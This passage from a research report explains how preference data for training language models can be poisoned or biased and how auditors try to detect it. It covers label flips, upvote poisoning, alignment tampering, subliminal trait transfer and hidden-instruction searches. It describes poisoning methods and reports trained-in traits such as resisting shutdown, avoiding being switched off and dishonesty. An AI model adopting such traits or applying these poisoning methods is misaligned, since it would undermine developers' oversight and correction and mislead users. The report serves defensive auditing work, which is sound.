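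Detectors have done much better on some other kinds of data. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for training data that combines images and text. Averaged over 19 attacks, the filter found 98.4% of the poisoned examples and wrongly flagged 5.4% of the clean ones. VDC, the best of the older filters, found 46.9% with a false alarm rate of 23.0%. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) describes a method for images of handwritten digits, an easier task because a digit has a right answer. The method found almost 90% of flipped labels and flagged 0.40% of the correct ones.

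The share of clean data that gets flagged matters a great deal when poisoning is rare. The table applies these rates to a hypothetical dataset of 100,000 examples, 1,000 of them poisoned.

| Detector | Bad examples found | Clean examples flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best outlier test on preference pairs | 86 | 4,950 | 1.7% |
| VDC on images and text | 469 | 22,770 | 2.0% |
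| Newer filter on images and text | 984 | 5,346 | 16% |
| Influence scores on digits | about 900 | 396 | about 69% |

A reviewer using the outlier test for preference pairs would have to read nearly 60 flagged pairs to find one poisoned pair, and more than 900 poisoned pairs would remain in the dataset.

Poisoned text written to look ordinary is hard to detect, even in data without preference labels. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) ran three anomaly detectors on example answers from crowdworkers, and most configurations found none of the poisoned examples.

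### Detectors that know what to look for

An auditor who suspects a particular kind of manipulation has a better chance of detecting it. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, used the technique described in the previous section, which estimates how much each training pair contributes to a reward model's behaviour. In one experiment, they flipped the labels on 6.56% of 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF to favour long answers, and in another they flipped 4.17% to favour sycophantic answers.

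To find the flips, the researchers assembled a small set of trusted pairs in which the better answer was short or free of flattery. They then looked for training pairs that made the reward model worse at predicting these trusted choices. The method's AUC was 0.80 for length and 0.71 for sycophancy, compared with about 0.6 for methods based on distance or uncertainty. At the same rate of false alarms, it found 14.8 percentage points more of the sycophantic flips than GPT-4o did.

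As few as 50 trusted pairs were enough, but they had to resemble the training data. When the researchers took them from a different dataset, the AUC for length fell to 0.62. The auditor also has to guess the manipulation, because a trusted set of short answers won't expose labels that favour a brand. These flips imitated careless annotators, whereas an attacker might choose flips that evade the test.

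The method also found real errors. In the original data, people judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious labels to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random. Most of these errors were probably honest mistakes, so a high influence score doesn't prove bad intent.

### Agreement checks and simple counts

Agreement between annotators can expose a dishonest one, but an overall average may hide the problem. Suppose honest annotators agree on 75% of pairs, and one annotator flips 30 of their 1,000 labels, all on pairs about one company's products. Their overall agreement falls to 73.5%, which is within normal variation. On those 30 pairs, however, it falls to about 25%, which is very unlikely to be chance. Auditors should calculate agreement separately for each topic and annotator.

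Comparing an annotator's labels with those of other annotators works only if the others are independent. A dishonest supplier could coordinate its annotators or change the labels after they finish. The buyer can have other people relabel some of the data, but a random sample won't reveal a small attack. If the supplier flipped 0.3% of the labels, a sample of 1,000 would contain about three flips among some 250 ordinary disagreements. Relabelling every pair on a few sensitive topics is a better use of the same money.

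*LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes a training platform that finds preference pairs on a chosen topic and reverses their labels. If this happens after the developer uploads the data, the developer's own copy is unchanged. The auditor needs the data the training program read, and can compare it with the developer's copy record by record.

Simple word counts would have exposed the Tesla attack. HH-RLHF's training set has 160,800 pairs, and "Tesla" originally appears 56 times in the chosen answers and 53 times in the rejected ones. Altering 3% of the pairs adds it to about 4,800 chosen answers, and the same number of prompts end with an identical question. Each pair looks harmless alone, but "Tesla" would be near the top of a list of words much more common in chosen answers than in rejected ones. *SAFER* proposes a more general form of this inspection, using features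 from a sparse autoencoder to find the preference pairs that matter most for safety. Flipped labels are harder to find by counting because they don't introduce new words.

Developers can also try to make training tolerate bad labels without finding them. When Fu and colleagues attacked a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the attack's average success score was 30.0 with ordinary DPO. A variant built for noisy labels reduced it only to 28.6, and the best alternative, IPO, reduced it to 22.7. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes training methods designed to handle a limited number of deliberately flipped labels. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that training on rule-based rewards gives an attacker no preference labels to alter, although the rules can have loopholes.

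### Votes from outsiders

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a user who can only write prompts and upvote or downvote the answers could teach a model something false. A simulated attacker wrote prompts that led the model to produce a planted statement some of the time, then upvoted the answers that contained it. The researchers mixed these votes with ordinary feedback and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the result using KTO, a method that learns from individual upvotes and downvotes.

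When 200 of 2,000 examples were malicious, the model endorsed a made-up animal on up to 65% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5%. For false financial news, the share rose from 34% to 81%. The number of malicious examples mattered more than their proportion. Mixing 100 of them with 10,000 ordinary examples still produced a 73% success rate. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed.

The effect was much weaker when the model answered in its own words. The model wrote insecure code in 60% of programming tasks, but it repeated the false facts only after far heavier poisoning. Even when half of 10,000 examples were malicious, the planted content appeared in 16% of open answers. With DPO, the rate on multiple-choice questions was 11%. A single user is therefore more likely to strengthen a bad behavior the model already has than to teach it a new fact.

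Because the absolute number of votes matters, a developer can't rely on ordinary users' votes to dilute an attacker's. Limiting how many votes from each account are used in training is a more direct protection, though an attacker could open more accounts. An auditor can group similar prompts across accounts and look for upvoted answers that repeat a claim from the user's prompt. An auditor can see these patterns only if the developer keeps the prompts and account records with the votes.

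### When honest annotators choose the biased answer

A model can skew its own preference data without anyone changing a label. Developers often ask annotators to compare answers written by the model being trained. If an unwanted trait tends to appear in the model's better answers, annotators who choose those answers will also choose the trait. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) named this problem in *Alignment Tampering* and built a model to demonstrate it.

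Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on two kinds of answers to prompts containing the phrase "can you". Some were accurate and safe but kept mentioning "AI", while the others never mentioned AI and told the user to do something harmful. For prompts without the phrase, the researchers used only bad answers that didn't mention AI. The resulting model mentioned AI in 42.4% of its answers to prompts with the phrase and 11.8% of its answers to prompts without it.

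The model then wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts from HH-RLHF. GPT-4.1 ranked them by qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers paired the best answer with the worst. Only the chosen answer mentioned AI in 41.21% of the pairs, while only the rejected answer did in 0.12%.

When the researchers showed GPT-4.1 pairs of answers that differed mainly in whether they mentioned AI, it preferred the one that didn't 79.4% of the time. People made choices similar to those GPT-4.1 made in the main experiment. Twenty participants picked the best and worst answers to about 1,000 prompts. In 36.05% of cases, the best answer mentioned AI and the worst did not, while the reverse happened in 1.31%.

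Before training on these preferences, 19.4% of the model's answers to test prompts mentioned AI. Reinforcement learning and DPO each raised the rate to 100%. Best-of-N sampling with 16 answers raised it from 20% to 60%. The answers also got better overall, so a developer who measured only quality would have considered the training a success.

The researchers repeated the best-of-N experiment with nine other traits, including sexism, promotion of Nike and a desire to avoid being switched off, and all nine became more common. The trigger phrase wasn't necessary. The rate of answers that mentioned AI rose from 11.0% to 33.2% even when those answers were only slightly better than the rest, but it didn't rise when the two kinds were about equally good.

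Biased pairs also affected models the researchers hadn't prepared in this way. After reinforcement learning with reward models trained on the same pairs, the rate rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in Qwen3-4B and from 11.0% to 15.0% in Llama-3.2-3B. In another experiment, the researchers mixed biased pairs into ordinary HH-RLHF data. The trait began to spread when these pairs made up 5% of the dataset, and it spread about as much as it had with the original tampered data.

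Hahm and colleagues trained the trait into their model on purpose, and it isn't known whether the same thing happens in ordinary training. Some common practices could create the necessary link between a trait and quality. For example, the chosen answers for Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 came from a large model and the rejected ones from a small model. In such data, any habit that only the large model has will appear in the better answers.

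### Why each component can pass its own test

Hahm and colleagues tried replacing their reward model, which had learned to favour the keyword, with four public ones that had never seen the tampered data. One was a version of the readable reward model described in the previous section. They first tested each model on counterfactual pairs in which only one answer mentioned AI. All four passed, scoring the answer with the keyword higher in only 13% to 30% of pairs. Yet when the researchers used these models for best-of-N sampling, mentions of AI still became more common.

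The scores from one of the four, Skywork-Reward, show why. In the counterfactual pairs, answers with the keyword averaged 3.2 and those without it 7.7, a penalty of 4.5 points. But among the tampered model's own answers, those with the keyword averaged −6.3 and those without it −37.4. The answers that mentioned AI were so much better in other ways that they led by 31 points despite the penalty.

An auditor who tested each component separately could therefore approve all of them. The guidelines were to choose good answers, the annotators did so, and the public reward models scored good answers highly. The fault was in the answers being compared, because the model rarely wrote a good one without the keyword.

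To catch this, an auditor has to test the reward model on answers from the policy it will train. The auditor can sample many answers to each prompt and compare the traits of the highest-scoring ones with those of the whole batch. The auditor doesn't need a theory of why a trait scores well to do this.

In the preference data, when only one of the two answers mentioned AI, that answer won 99.7% of the time (41.21 / (41.21 + 0.12)). A method such as WIMHF, which searches for features that predict the labels, would probably find a pattern this strong. But it couldn't show whether annotators liked the keyword or the quality that came with it, because the dataset has almost no pairs in which the answer with the keyword was worse. A trait that is harder to put into words than "mentions AI" would also be harder to find this way.

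### Looking for clusters of answers

Hahm and colleagues also propose a test that doesn't require the auditor to know the trait. A tampered model writes two distinct kinds of answers to the same prompt, and one kind earns higher rewards. The test looks for this split:

1. Draw 512 answers to a prompt and convert each into a list of numbers, using a language model's internal state at the end of the answer.
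2. Divide the answers into a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring half.
3. Using 256 of the answers, find the direction in these numbers that best separates the two halves. This step is called linear discriminant analysis.
4. Place the other 256 answers along that direction and apply the dip test, which checks whether they form more than one peak.

A prompt counts as suspicious if the dip test gives a p-value below 0.01. The test flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the tampered model and two of 200 for an ordinary model fine-tuned on HH-RLHF.

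It was much less reliable at identifying which prompts contained the trigger, with an AUC of 0.74. The reported false positive rate of 56% appears to be the share of flags that were wrong, since the reported precision was 0.44, meaning 22 of the 50 flagged prompts contained the trigger and 28 did not. Recall was 0.56, so about 39 prompts contained the trigger in total. The test therefore missed about 17 of them and wrongly flagged 28 of the other 161, a false positive rate of about 17%.

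Some of these errors have ordinary explanations. Answers without the keyword also varied in quality, and the reward model could separate the better ones from the worse. The tampered model sometimes mentioned AI when the trigger was absent, so a few of the false alarms may have been correct.

The flagged prompts gave only a weak hint about the trigger. The most common two-word phrase in them was "can you", with 28 occurrences, but "of the" had 27 and "in the" had 26. An auditor who didn't already know the trigger would have to compare these counts with those in unflagged prompts.

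The test is more useful as a warning about a whole model, since 50 flags against two is a large difference. But the researchers compared the tampered model with only one ordinary model. A harmless model that sometimes refuses a request and sometimes complies might also produce two clusters with different rewards, so the auditor still has to read answers from both clusters to learn how they differ.

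### Remedies that reduced quality along with the trait

Hahm and colleagues tested three reward models designed to resist misleading features. InfoRM is meant to discard information irrelevant to the preference, WARM averages the weights of several reward models, and RRM adds training pairs in which the rejected answer was written for a different prompt. In counterfactual pairs, all three still scored the version with the keyword higher, from 63% of the time for RRM to 97% for WARM.

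During reinforcement learning with WARM, mentions of AI rose to 100%, and the trained model's answers beat the starting model's in more than 90% of comparisons. Mentions of AI peaked at 59% with InfoRM and 67% with RRM, but the answers also improved less, winning at most 64% and 70% of comparisons. In best-of-N sampling, mentions of AI became more common with all three.

The researchers also tried collecting new preferences on the improved model's answers and retraining the reward model, over five rounds. This eventually slowed the spread of the trait because the improved model mentioned AI so often that both answers in most new pairs contained the word. Such pairs can't teach a reward model to prefer it. By the fifth round, the share of pairs in which only the chosen answer mentioned AI had fallen from 41% to 17%. But the quality of the answers also improved more slowly.

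These remedies did not change the model's answers, in which the trait and quality were still correlated. The experiment in which both kinds of answers were about equally good suggests a more direct repair. Once an auditor has identified the trait, the developer can add good answers without it, written by people or an unrelated model, and pair them with worse answers that have it. Hahm and colleagues did not test this.

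## What can a full reading of the training data still miss?

In the alignment tampering experiment, the unwanted trait was visible in the data because the chosen answers kept mentioning AI. Other traits leave no visible trace, so an auditor could read every pair, agree with every label, and still fail to predict what the trained model will do.

### Traits that pass through numbers

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data whose content appears unrelated to it. Cloud, Le and colleagues first described the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), and *Nature* published a peer-reviewed account, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, in 2026.

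The researchers told a "teacher" model in its standing instructions that it loved owls, then asked it to continue lists of random numbers. A filter kept only answers made up of numbers and punctuation. They then fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the same model without the owl instruction, on these lists. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the fine-tuning. Numbers from a teacher with no favourite animal, or with a different one, did not have this effect.

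Worse traits can pass the same way. The team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which makes a model give harmful answers on many other subjects. They then had it write lists of numbers and removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student model trained on the rest gave misaligned answers to about 10% of neutral questions, roughly ten times the rate of the controls. A student trained instead on the model's correct solutions to school mathematics problems did so about 8% of the time, compared with under 1% for controls.

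When Cloud and colleagues put the number lists into a model's prompt instead of training on them, the model's favourite animal didn't change, so an AI judge that only reads the data is unlikely to notice the trait. The trait passed only between models with the same or a closely matched starting point. The researchers prove that if a teacher has taken one small training step from a shared starting point, a student that imitates it on any data will almost always move partly in the same direction.

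Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) consider the effect fragile in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small adapter and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. In their experiments on open models, medium-sized adapters usually passed on the trait best, and full fine-tuning didn't pass it on at all. The effect also varied with the standing instructions. One student named the wolf 50% of the time under the instructions used in training, but 20% under ChatGPT-style instructions and 13% with none.

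These results depend on the training settings. Full fine-tuning can also pass on a trait with a retuned learning rate and far more than the 10,000 examples used here. An auditor who finds no effect with one set of training settings can't assume that the data is safe with another.

### A biased judge and a neutral student

The biased model wrote the training data in those experiments, but in preference training it may only choose between answers that another model wrote. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) tested whether these choices alone can pass on a trait.

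The researchers used two copies of Qwen 2.5 7B, one as the student and one as the judge. The student had no special instructions and wrote five continuations of each number list. The judge calculated the probability of each continuation twice, once under a neutral instruction and once under an instruction to love a certain animal. The continuation whose log-probability rose most under the animal instruction became the chosen answer, and the one with the smallest rise or largest fall became the rejected answer. The researchers then trained the student on up to 30,000 of these pairs with DPO.

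The experiment had two controls. In one, the judge used only the neutral instruction. The other used the biased judge's pairs with "chosen" and "rejected" swapped, which should make the target animal less popular. Each model answered 50 multiple-choice questions about its favourite of five animals. The table compares the original and swapped versions with the neutral control. The shifts appear to be percentage points of probability, and the win rate is the share of questions on which the model gave the target animal a higher probability than the control did.

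| Target animal | Shift, biased labels | Shift, swapped labels | Win rate, biased labels | Win rate, swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.5 | −7.9 | 80% | 2% |
| Lion | +9.5 | −3.7 | 96% | 4% |
| Panda | +0.3 | −1.1 | 44% | 28% |

The swapped labels are the most convincing control, because reversing them moved the preference for cats and lions in the opposite direction even though the pairs contained the same numbers. The effect for pandas was close to zero. The reported margins of error reflect only the number of questions, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

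The judge used by Magistrali and colleagues picked both a winner and a loser from five continuations. There are 20 ways to do that, so each label could carry up to about 4.3 bits, not the one bit per example they describe. The one-bit figure fits an ordinary AI judge, which is given two answers and names the better one.

When the researchers tried a judge of that kind, the effect mostly disappeared. The student trained on its labels should have preferred the target animal more than the student trained on swapped labels did, but this happened on 0% of questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. With a judge that they had also fine-tuned to love the animal, the figures rose to 84% for lions and 62% for pandas, but only 2% for cats. The experiments show that labels can carry a hidden trait, but not that ordinary AI judges pass traits on reliably.

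A second round of DPO weakened the effect for all three animals, while a second round of supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers strengthened it.

### Ordinary pairs that add up

*Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) introduced logit-linear selection, which can plant a trait in a model using ordinary preference pairs. Someone who uses it only has to choose which pairs go into the dataset, without changing any words or flipping any labels.

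The method starts with an instruction s that describes the trait, such as "You really love owls". A model then scores each pair:

w = [log P(chosen | s, prompt) − log P(rejected | s, prompt)] − [log P(chosen | prompt) − log P(rejected | prompt)]

The first bracket is the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities when the model is given the instruction, and the second is the same difference without it. The score is how much the instruction increases the difference.

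In an invented pair, a user asks how to get candle wax out of a tablecloth. The chosen answer suggests freezing the wax first, and the rejected one suggests using a hot iron right away. Without the owl instruction, their log-probabilities are −80.0 and −84.0, a gap of 4.0. With it, they are −81.2 and −85.5, a gap of 4.3. The score is the difference between the gaps, 0.3, so the instruction multiplied the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one by e^0.3, or about 1.35. The remaining steps in Stanford's *Subliminal Effects* (2026) are to adjust the scores for length, discard negative ones, and keep the highest-scoring fraction.

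Nobody reading the tablecloth pair would think of owls, and its label is sensible. Aden-Ali and colleagues explain the effect by treating each pair as a vector and each trait as a direction. Most pairs have nothing to do with owls, but they point very slightly towards or away from the owl direction. Suppose each selected pair pushes the model by 0.02 towards owls and by 1 towards or away from some other trait at random. The owl push is negligible in a single pair, but over 25,000 pairs it adds up to 500, while the random pushes mostly cancel and typically leave about 158 (the square root of 25,000).

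In their lecture notes *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Syla and Li (2026) point out that showing a few examples to an AI judge has the same weakness as reading them one at a time. The experiments they discuss excluded pairs directly related to the target trait, but models trained on the remaining selection still came to prefer a particular animal, answer in a language that didn't appear in the data, or adopt the persona of an evil ruler.

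Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, used a small Olmo 2 model to select 25,000 of 740,000 pairs from Tulu 2.5, a public preference dataset. They then trained that model and four others, including a Llama and a Qwen model, on the selected pairs. These pairs increased the targeted trait, sycophancy or misalignment, more than randomly chosen pairs did. Unlike the number lists, they also affected models unrelated to the one that selected them, so an attacker may not need to know which model a developer plans to train.

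Blank and colleagues found that the selection method produced more sycophantic models from Tulu 2.5 but made little difference with preference data like Olmo 3's, which had increased sycophancy even without it. Removing up to 60,000 examples that a data attribution method linked to sycophancy had only a weak effect, although the same approach worked for other behaviours. One would expect such a weak effect if many examples across the whole dataset each contributed slightly to sycophancy.

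An auditor could calculate the same scores for a dataset, but only for a trait they already suspected. Unusually many positive scores, compared with similar data from elsewhere, would suggest selection.

### Searching for the hidden instruction

Hu and colleagues developed a method called SALVE that looks for the trait without a guess. It relies on the idea that if a model wrote the data while following a hidden instruction, giving the original model that instruction should make the data easier to predict. They prove that, under idealised conditions, no other instruction predicts the data as well. The search has three steps:

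1. Keep the model fixed and place a list of adjustable vectors, called a soft prompt, where its standing instructions would go. Adjust the vectors until the model predicts the training data as well as possible.
2. Ask the model to write out its instructions. This turns the soft prompt, which people can't read, into ordinary text.
3. Build the text sentence by sentence. In each round, generate 64 candidates, measure how well each predicts a sample of the training data, and keep the best four.

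SALVE recovered prompts from lists of numbers written by teacher models instructed to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls. Of 20 recovered prompts, 18 named the right animal. LARGO, an earlier method that also asks the model to describe a soft prompt, succeeded 17 times, while seven other search methods never did. Asking the model therefore seems to matter more than the sentence-by-sentence search. When the researchers gave SALVE's prompts to a model as instructions, it named the animal 88% of the time, compared with 98% for the original instructions.

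SALVE also recovered the trait from data that hadn't noticeably changed the student. Two Llama models barely responded to the usual training on number lists, but they picked up the preference when the researchers added 16 random tokens to the models' standing instructions. An auditor could use such a search to find data that is harmless only under the current training recipe.

For the pairs chosen by logit-linear selection, the researchers ran the search three times on each of the five models. An AI auditor read each recovered prompt and made five guesses about how training would change the model, and an AI judge checked the guesses against the real trait. For almost every model, at least one of the three prompts often led the auditor to the right answer. On randomly chosen pairs, SALVE almost always returned a generic prompt, and the auditor's success rate was close to zero. The random pairs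 served as a control because a model asked to reveal its instructions might invent sinister ones for any dataset.

Some individual searches still failed, and some successful ones produced prompts containing nonsense. One prompt recovered from the sycophancy data began with a promise to give only compliments, followed by a warning that its author was "very judgmental about carbs". Prompts from the Qwen model switched into Chinese. An auditor who didn't know the trait would have to repeat the search and test the trained model for each recurring theme.

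Hu and colleagues tested only datasets built to contain a hidden effect. They also warn that a single prompt may capture only a dataset's most prominent effect. In real preference data, that effect could be one the developer wanted, such as more detailed answers, and a weaker unwanted trait might never appear in the prompt.

### Faults inherited from pretraining

If a model had a fault before anyone collected preferences, the labels may contain no evidence of it. *Aligning to What?* (Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi et al., 2025) studied a bias of this kind, in the traits that models associate with speakers of African American English.

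Their test adapts a method from sociolinguistics in which people hear the same message in two accents and then describe the speakers. The researchers put a tweet in African American English, or a version with the same meaning in Standard American English, into a sentence such as "He says '…'. He is". They compared the probabilities of adjectives coming next. Each adjective's score is the average natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so an adjective that is always twice as likely after the African American English version scores 0.69.

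Before any feedback training, Llama 3 8B associated both very favourable and very unfavourable traits with African American English and neutral traits with Standard American English. Training on HH-RLHF with DPO or either of two other methods left this pattern largely intact. Longer training, other preference datasets and a version of the data translated into African American English didn't remove it either.

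DPO raised the scores by an average of 0.175, which multiplies the probability ratio by about 1.19. But the increase was similar for every trait, so the pattern stayed the same. When supervised fine-tuning came first, the average change was only 0.053. Associations with explicit racial terms changed more easily.

The preference data may have contained little that would change the models' attitudes to dialect. If the two answers in a pair rarely differ in their attitude to a dialect, annotators' choices between them can't measure a preference about that attitude or correct it. Barnhart and colleagues acknowledge that nobody designed these datasets to remove the bias. They also trained only adapters. Meta's Llama 3 Instruct, which had much more training, showed a flatter pattern but associated most traits with Standard American English, so heavier training had replaced one bias with another.

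Pretraining can also affect how a model behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on varying amounts of text about AI. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse, while adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but didn't eliminate them.

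An auditor can find inherited faults by running the same test on the model before and after feedback training. If a fault is equally strong in both tests, correcting labels is unlikely to help, but new preference data aimed at the fault might.

### Narrow data with broad effects

An auditor can understand what the training data contains and still not foresee how it will affect the model. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code and found that they also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. A model stayed aligned when the users in its training data had explicitly asked for insecure code. An auditor who checked only the code would have found the same flaws in both datasets.

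Even facts that would not worry an auditor individually can have this effect. An interview by Qureshi (2026) with Owain Evans, who worked on these experiments, describes a model that was trained on Adolf Hitler's tastes, such as his favourite soup and composer, and began to identify as him.

By late 2026, emergent misalignment was well established. The original work had appeared in *Nature*, and similar side effects had turned up in deployed models. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that a dataset of business skills had made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. Researchers still disagree about the cause. One theory is that training makes a model adopt the kind of character who would write the answers in its training data. Another is that the effect is ordinary learning from data.

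### Can anyone predict the side effects?

Ye and colleagues used automated searches to build 6,575 small datasets, most with about 150 questions and answers. Each dataset made a model more likely to show one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or acting distressed. One dataset consisted of everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet the model trained on it apologised repeatedly when criticised.

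The researchers asked machine learning researchers which of the eight behaviours each dataset in a sample of 64 would cause. The 21 participants who passed an attention check were right 63% of the time. Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time, because most datasets caused several of the behaviours and any of them counted as a correct answer. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86% of the time.

These figures overstate how well both GPT-5.6 Sol and the human experts did. About 67% of the datasets made the model trained on them more likely to resist shutdown, so always giving that answer would have beaten the experts. GPT-5.6 Sol often gave that answer. When only the behaviour targeted by the search was counted, the experts scored 21%, compared with 12.5% expected from guessing. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57%, so it still missed the intended effect in more than four cases out of ten.

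Other tools examine the model's internal activity. A persona vector is a direction in that activity that corresponds to a trait, such as sycophancy. An auditor can measure how strongly the training answers point in that direction to estimate whether training will strengthen the trait. As with logit-linear scores, the auditor has to choose which traits to check. Ye and colleagues released their datasets partly so that others could test such methods.

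A developer can also train a small model on the data and test its behaviour. Ye and colleagues built their datasets using a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and 72% of the datasets had the same side effect in all five other models tested, the largest of which had 14 billion. Among the datasets whose effects no AI auditor had predicted, the share was 53%. A trial run could therefore reveal many effects that reading would miss, but only in behaviours the developer thinks to test. Some datasets also did not produce their effect again when the researchers repeated the training, so one run without side effects is weak evidence that the data is safe.

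## Who gets to see the data and the instructions?

An auditor cannot relabel preference pairs, probe a reward model or do a trial training run without material that developers usually keep private. Much of the research on preference data has therefore used public datasets such as HH-RLHF, which may differ considerably from the data behind current commercial models.

### What an outside auditor would need

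Casper and colleagues ended their 2023 survey with a list of details that developers should disclose to the public or to auditors. The items on feedback and reward models were:

- how the developer selected and trained annotators, since they could be malicious, unrepresentative or not up to the task;
- how it chose the examples they judged and, if these came from a public application, how it guarded against poisoning;
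- the type of feedback, such as binary choices or ratings;
- its quality checks, and how consistently annotators agreed;
- the loss function of the reward model, and whether it treated disagreement as noise;
- tests of the reward model, including deliberate attempts to make it fail.

They also asked for a description of the pretraining data, tests of the finished policy, reports on audits, and plans for correcting failures after release. They didn't list the annotation guidelines separately, but an auditor who asks how the developer trained its annotators should expect to receive them.

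Lambert, Gilbert and Zick published a set of questions in the same year, some of which are harder to answer from documents. These include whether professional annotators follow their instructions or their own values, whether labelling many examples in a row shifts their preferences, and whether a choice about healthcare should count for as much as one about food. To answer the second, an auditor would need the time of each label and repeated items. They also pointed out that outsiders can look for weaknesses in a closed chatbot by typing prompts, but can't do the same with a private reward model, which the developer may use again to train its next model.

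### What companies publish

Companies are most open about how they want their models to behave. Anyone can compare a model's answers with OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution, but neither document shows what training rewarded. OpenAI's accounts of the sycophantic ChatGPT update and the goblins identified particular reward signals, but the company published these accounts after something had gone wrong and chose which figures to include.

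Less information is public about annotators. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of an index that compares developers' disclosures, lists human annotation as one of Anthropic's data sources, along with web crawling, licensing, the company's products and internal data generation. An auditor would still need to know who the annotators were and what instructions they had.

Technical reports on models with downloadable weights, such as GLM-5 and Nemotron, describe the mix of reward signals in more detail, and outsiders can run the models. But knowing that an AI judge scored the answers is much less useful than seeing the judge's rubric and a sample of its scores.

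### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators have mostly tested models shortly before release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving evaluators early versions of models and, in some cases, the models' written reasoning. The evaluators signed non-disclosure agreements and needed OpenAI's written approval to publish. The contract excerpts define the agreement's terms as confidential.

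Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late. A model can cause harm inside the company before release, and many risks depend on the company's controls as well as on the model. Another reason to audit training signals earlier is that different rewards can produce similar behaviour in the finished model.

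In October 2026, Anthropic let six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, into its offices. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), their access is similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls within those categories.

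In *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) gives examples of what Anthropic withholds from the third-party evaluator METR, including customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models. Anthropic's reasons for withholding architecture are that evaluators also work with its competitors and that architecture is seldom relevant to risk, though it may share architectural details when they are relevant. The examples don't include preference data, reward models or annotation guidelines, so METR can presumably ask for them. But METR might not see users' conversations or their ratings of answers, depending on how Anthropic defines customer data.

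OpenAI followed in November with four partners: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's description of what each partner will examine, and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out Transluce's terms in detail. The table shows how close three of these assessments come to the training signals.

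| Evaluator | What it will assess at OpenAI | Training material it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | whether training encouraged models to subvert oversight, and whether they do so in tests or internal use | selected training checkpoints, relevant training data, records of training interventions |
| METR | misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | checkpoints, transcripts from training, monitoring records |
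| Transluce | the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | many transcripts from earlier training runs |

Goodfire will study the internal workings of models to help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

OpenAI lists "training and evaluation data" among the resources it may share, but doesn't mention preference labels, reward models or annotators' guidelines separately. Apollo's assessment is the closest to an audit of reward signals. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, and one of its two public reports will be about training incentives. If METR's transcripts came with the reward for each answer, METR could repeat the comparison that led OpenAI to the goblin signal, but OpenAI's description of the transcripts doesn't mention rewards.

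Evaluators may also struggle to find out what material exists. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable to that. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

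Conversations with employees matter a great deal in an audit of training signals, because an engineer who helped design a rubric may remember why a clause is there, or that the company replaced it halfway through training. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a finding, Apollo can say so.

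### What happens to the findings

Redaction terms don't reliably predict what readers will see. In October, METR published a review of part of an Anthropic risk report under older terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any of it. They also state that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed none of their own conclusions.

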